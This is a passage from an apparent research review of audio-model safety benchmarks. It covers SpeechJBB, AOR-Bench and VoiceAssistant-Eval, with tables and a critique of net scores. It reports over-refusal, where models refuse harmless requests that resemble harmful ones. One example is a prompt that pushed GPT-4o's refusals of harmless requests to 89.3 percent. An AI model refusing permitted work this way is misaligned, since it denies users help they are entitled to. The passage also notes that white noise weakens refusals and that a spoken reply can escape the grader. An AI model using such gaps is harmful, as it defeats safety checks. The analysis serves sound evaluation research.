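Yang, Qu and colleagues calculate a net score by subtracting the rise in the over-refusal rate from the fall in the unsafe answer rate. They consider a method ineffective if it raises over-refusal by as many points as it cuts unsafe answers. This is a useful check against models that refuse everything, but the two percentages have different denominators, so the score doesn't show how many people each change affects.

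Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. Training cuts its unsafe answer rate from 40 to 10 percent and raises its over-refusal rate from 2 to 7 percent, for a net score of +25. The model then gives 3 fewer unsafe answers (1 instead of 4) but refuses about 50 more harmless requests (about 69 instead of about 20).

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a harmful answer is. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and let one harmful answer be as bad as $c$ unnecessary refusals. Training is worthwhile if

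$$c\,h\,\Delta U > (1-h)\,\Delta O,$$

where $\Delta U$ is the fall in unsafe answers and $\Delta O$ the rise in over-refusal. In the example, $c$ must exceed $49.5/3 = 16.5$. Most people would accept that for instructions to make a poison, but perhaps not for an insulting joke.

The net score's equal weighting is correct only when $c = (1-h)/h$, where $h$ is the fraction of requests that are harmful and $c$ is the number of refused harmless requests that are as bad as one harmful answer. This makes $c$ equal to 99 if 1 percent of requests are harmful, and 1 if half are. A developer who uses the score therefore makes an unstated value judgment about how bad harmful answers are relative to refusals, and that judgment changes with the assistant's users.

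On fully spoken questions to Qwen2-Audio, training only the first word of the reply cut the rate of unsafe answers by 1.09 percentage points more than Reshaping Representation Space did, but raised over-refusal by 8.05 points more. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, that means about 0.11 fewer harmful answers and 80 more refusals of harmless requests per 1,000 requests. At that rate, first-word training is better only if a harmful answer is more than about 730 times as bad as a refusal.

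These counts probably overstate refusals in everyday use. They apply the over-refusal rate to every harmless request, but the tests measure that rate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and people mostly ask assistants about things like the weather. FSD's 42-point rise on lookalike questions would mean 416 extra refusals per 1,000 requests, while its 1.4-point rise on ordinary audio questions would mean 14. A developer can get a better estimate by weighting the two rates by the share of real requests in each group.

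A smaller flaw in the score is that Yang, Qu and colleagues subtract the same over-refusal figure for mixed, typed and fully spoken prompts, so the net scores can't show whether a model became more cautious with one kind of prompt than with another.

### Harmless requests that models already refuse

Any rise in over-refusal adds to the refusals a model already makes. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) measured this baseline for nine models in *SpeechJBB*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests from JailbreakBench, translated them from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and converted them to synthetic speech. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the results. GPT-4.1 then classified each reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer or a reply that missed the point.

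The table covers requests in a single language, averaged over the five languages.

| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 2.0 | 96.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.6 | 87.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0 | 86.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17.4 | 80.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 19.4 | 79.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.5 | 76.6 | 2.7 |
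| Audio Flamingo 3 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3n | 39.4 | 56.0 | 4.6 |
| SALMONN | 61.8 | 27.6 | 24.8 |
| Average | 24.6 | 70.9 | 16.4 |

Voxtral refused almost no harmless requests, but it also refused only about half of the harmful ones. The models from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro show some sign of a trade-off, since Gemini was safer but refused more harmless requests. The trade-off doesn't account for every difference between models, though. Gemma 4 refused about as many harmless requests as GPT-4o but answered more than three times as many harmful ones.

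SALMONN appears to do poorly on both safety and helpfulness, but many of its refusals may be failures to respond, because Ceccatelli and colleagues counted an empty reply as a refusal. In a separate test, SALMONN gave no answer to 35 percent of spoken school mathematics problems, and it could barely transcribe speech. Gemma 3n gave no answer to 91 percent of the same problems, so its 39.4 percent refusal rate may also be too high.

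The harmless requests also resembled harmful ones. One was for a program that encrypts a user's file system, as a counterpart to a request for ransomware. An average refusal rate of 24.6 percent on such requests doesn't mean that models refuse a quarter of what people ask them.

When Ceccatelli and colleagues mixed two languages other than English in one sentence, correct answers to harmless requests fell from 70.9 to 55.7 percent. Refusals rose only from 24.6 to 27.3 percent, while replies that missed the point rose from 4.6 to 16.7 percent. Tracking only over-refusal would therefore overlook most of the decline.

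They also tried a prompt that told the models to work out what an unclear request meant in English and check its intent before replying. Averaged over all the language settings, GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests rose by 1.6 points, while its refusals of harmless ones rose by 78.5 points, to 89.3 percent. For Qwen3-Omni, the increases were 7.4 and 43.1 points. The safety prompt that Roh and colleagues used to repair fine-tuned models may also increase refusals of harmless requests.

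### Background sound that makes speech harmless

In AOR-Bench, background sound makes alarming speech harmless, whereas SpeechJBB's harmless requests are harmless because of their words. Yang, Chun and colleagues generated videos of 50 scenes, such as cooking, sports and emergency response, and kept only the sound. For each scene, they wrote ten utterances that sound harmful alone but make sense in the scene, then mixed the speech with the background. People who checked a tenth of the recordings judged 92 percent of the utterances harmful alone and 95 percent harmless with the background.

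Over-refusal varied by scene as well as by model. Kimi-Audio refused 2.5 percent of the cooking recordings and 63.6 percent of the farming ones. Describing the background in text reduced over-refusal in every model, so part of the problem is that the models make too little use of the sound.

To measure the trade-off with under-refusal, meaning failure to refuse harmful requests, the researchers also played each utterance without its background. If $T$ is the share of these that a model refuses and $O$ is its over-refusal rate, its score is

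$$\frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}.$$

A model's combined score is high only if it refuses harmful speech and answers harmless requests. Qwen2-Audio scored highest, at 82.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 48.0. Their scores and over-refusal rates imply that both refused about 83 percent of the harmful speech, but Qwen2-Audio refused 17.8 percent of harmless requests while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 66.2 percent. GPT-Audio-Mini refused 20.2 percent of harmless requests but had the lowest score, 39.2, because it refused only about a quarter of the harmful speech.

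Qwen2-Audio may lead on AOR-Bench because background sound weakens its refusals, not because it understands the scenes. That weakness would raise its score because the benchmark's harmful recordings have no background sound. Other studies found that noise or silence can weaken refusals in some audio models. In the SEA study, adding three seconds of white noise before a harmful spoken phrase raised Qwen2-Audio's unsafe answer rate from 24 to 34 percent. Testing the same utterances over unrelated background sound, where they remain harmful, would distinguish the two explanations.

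One of two remedies tried by Yang, Chun and colleagues was a prompt asking the model to reason about the scene and the speaker's intent before replying. It cut over-refusal from 43.0 to 18.0 percent for GPT-Audio and from 43.2 to 20.6 percent for MiMo-V2-Omni. Their main results for this prompt cover only the harmless recordings, so they don't show whether it also weakened refusals of harmful speech. The extra reasoning would also delay a spoken reply.

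The other remedy was to subtract a refusal vector from the activations of three open models. Over-refusal fell, but so did correct refusals, and the combined score got worse. This would be expected if models use the same mechanism to refuse harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful, because weakening it would make them more willing to answer both.

### Safety and ability in models that speak

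All of these over-refusal tests score what a model writes. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAssistant-Eval*, tested models that speak, using 10,497 questions across 13 kinds of task, with safety as one of them. The users' requests are spoken, and the score depends on the spoken reply as well as the written one. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{content} \times \text{speech quality} \times \text{consistency}.$$

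A judge model rates the content of the written reply, a program rates how natural the speech sounds, and the consistency score measures how closely a transcript of the speech matches the text. The table gives the scores for safety, general assistance and reasoning.

| Model | Safety | General assistance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-live-2.5-flash | 80.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 |
| Freeze-Omni | 79.8 | 12.1 | 25.2 |
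| GPT-4o-Audio | 74.5 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-Omni2-32B | 73.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 71.9 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 62.3 | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 44.4 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Moshi (male voice) | 23.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 16.0 | 34.6 | 19.3 |

The safety column reflects speech quality and consistency as well as content, so it is not a refusal rate. Kimi-Audio refuses nearly all blunt harmful requests in other tests but scores only 44.4 here. It averaged 0.545 for speech quality and 0.836 for consistency across the speaking tasks, so even perfect content would score about 46. This estimate is rough because both averages include tasks other than safety, but the low score probably reflects the model's voice far more than its refusals.

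The score is also a weak check on whether the spoken reply keeps the written refusal. If a model writes "I cannot help you break into that account" but says "can" instead of "cannot", the judge reads the written refusal and gives full marks for content. The speech lacks 3 of the 34 letters, so consistency drops to 0.91, and the reply loses only 9 percent of its score even though it offers help with a break-in.

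Freeze-Omni has the best safety score of any open model but one of the lowest scores for general assistance, at 12.1. Wang, Ren and colleagues credit explicit alignment training for its safety, but it more likely comes from the model's frozen text model, which already refused harmful requests. Freeze-Omni answered trivia about 10 points worse than the text model alone, which is too small a loss to explain the low assistance score. That combined score does not separate mishearing from poor answers or a poor voice.

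Over-refusal could also produce this pattern, since a model that refused many ordinary requests would score well on safety and badly on assistance. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* does not report an over-refusal rate. Playing SpeechJBB's harmless requests to Freeze-Omni and counting refusals in transcripts of its spoken replies would settle the question.
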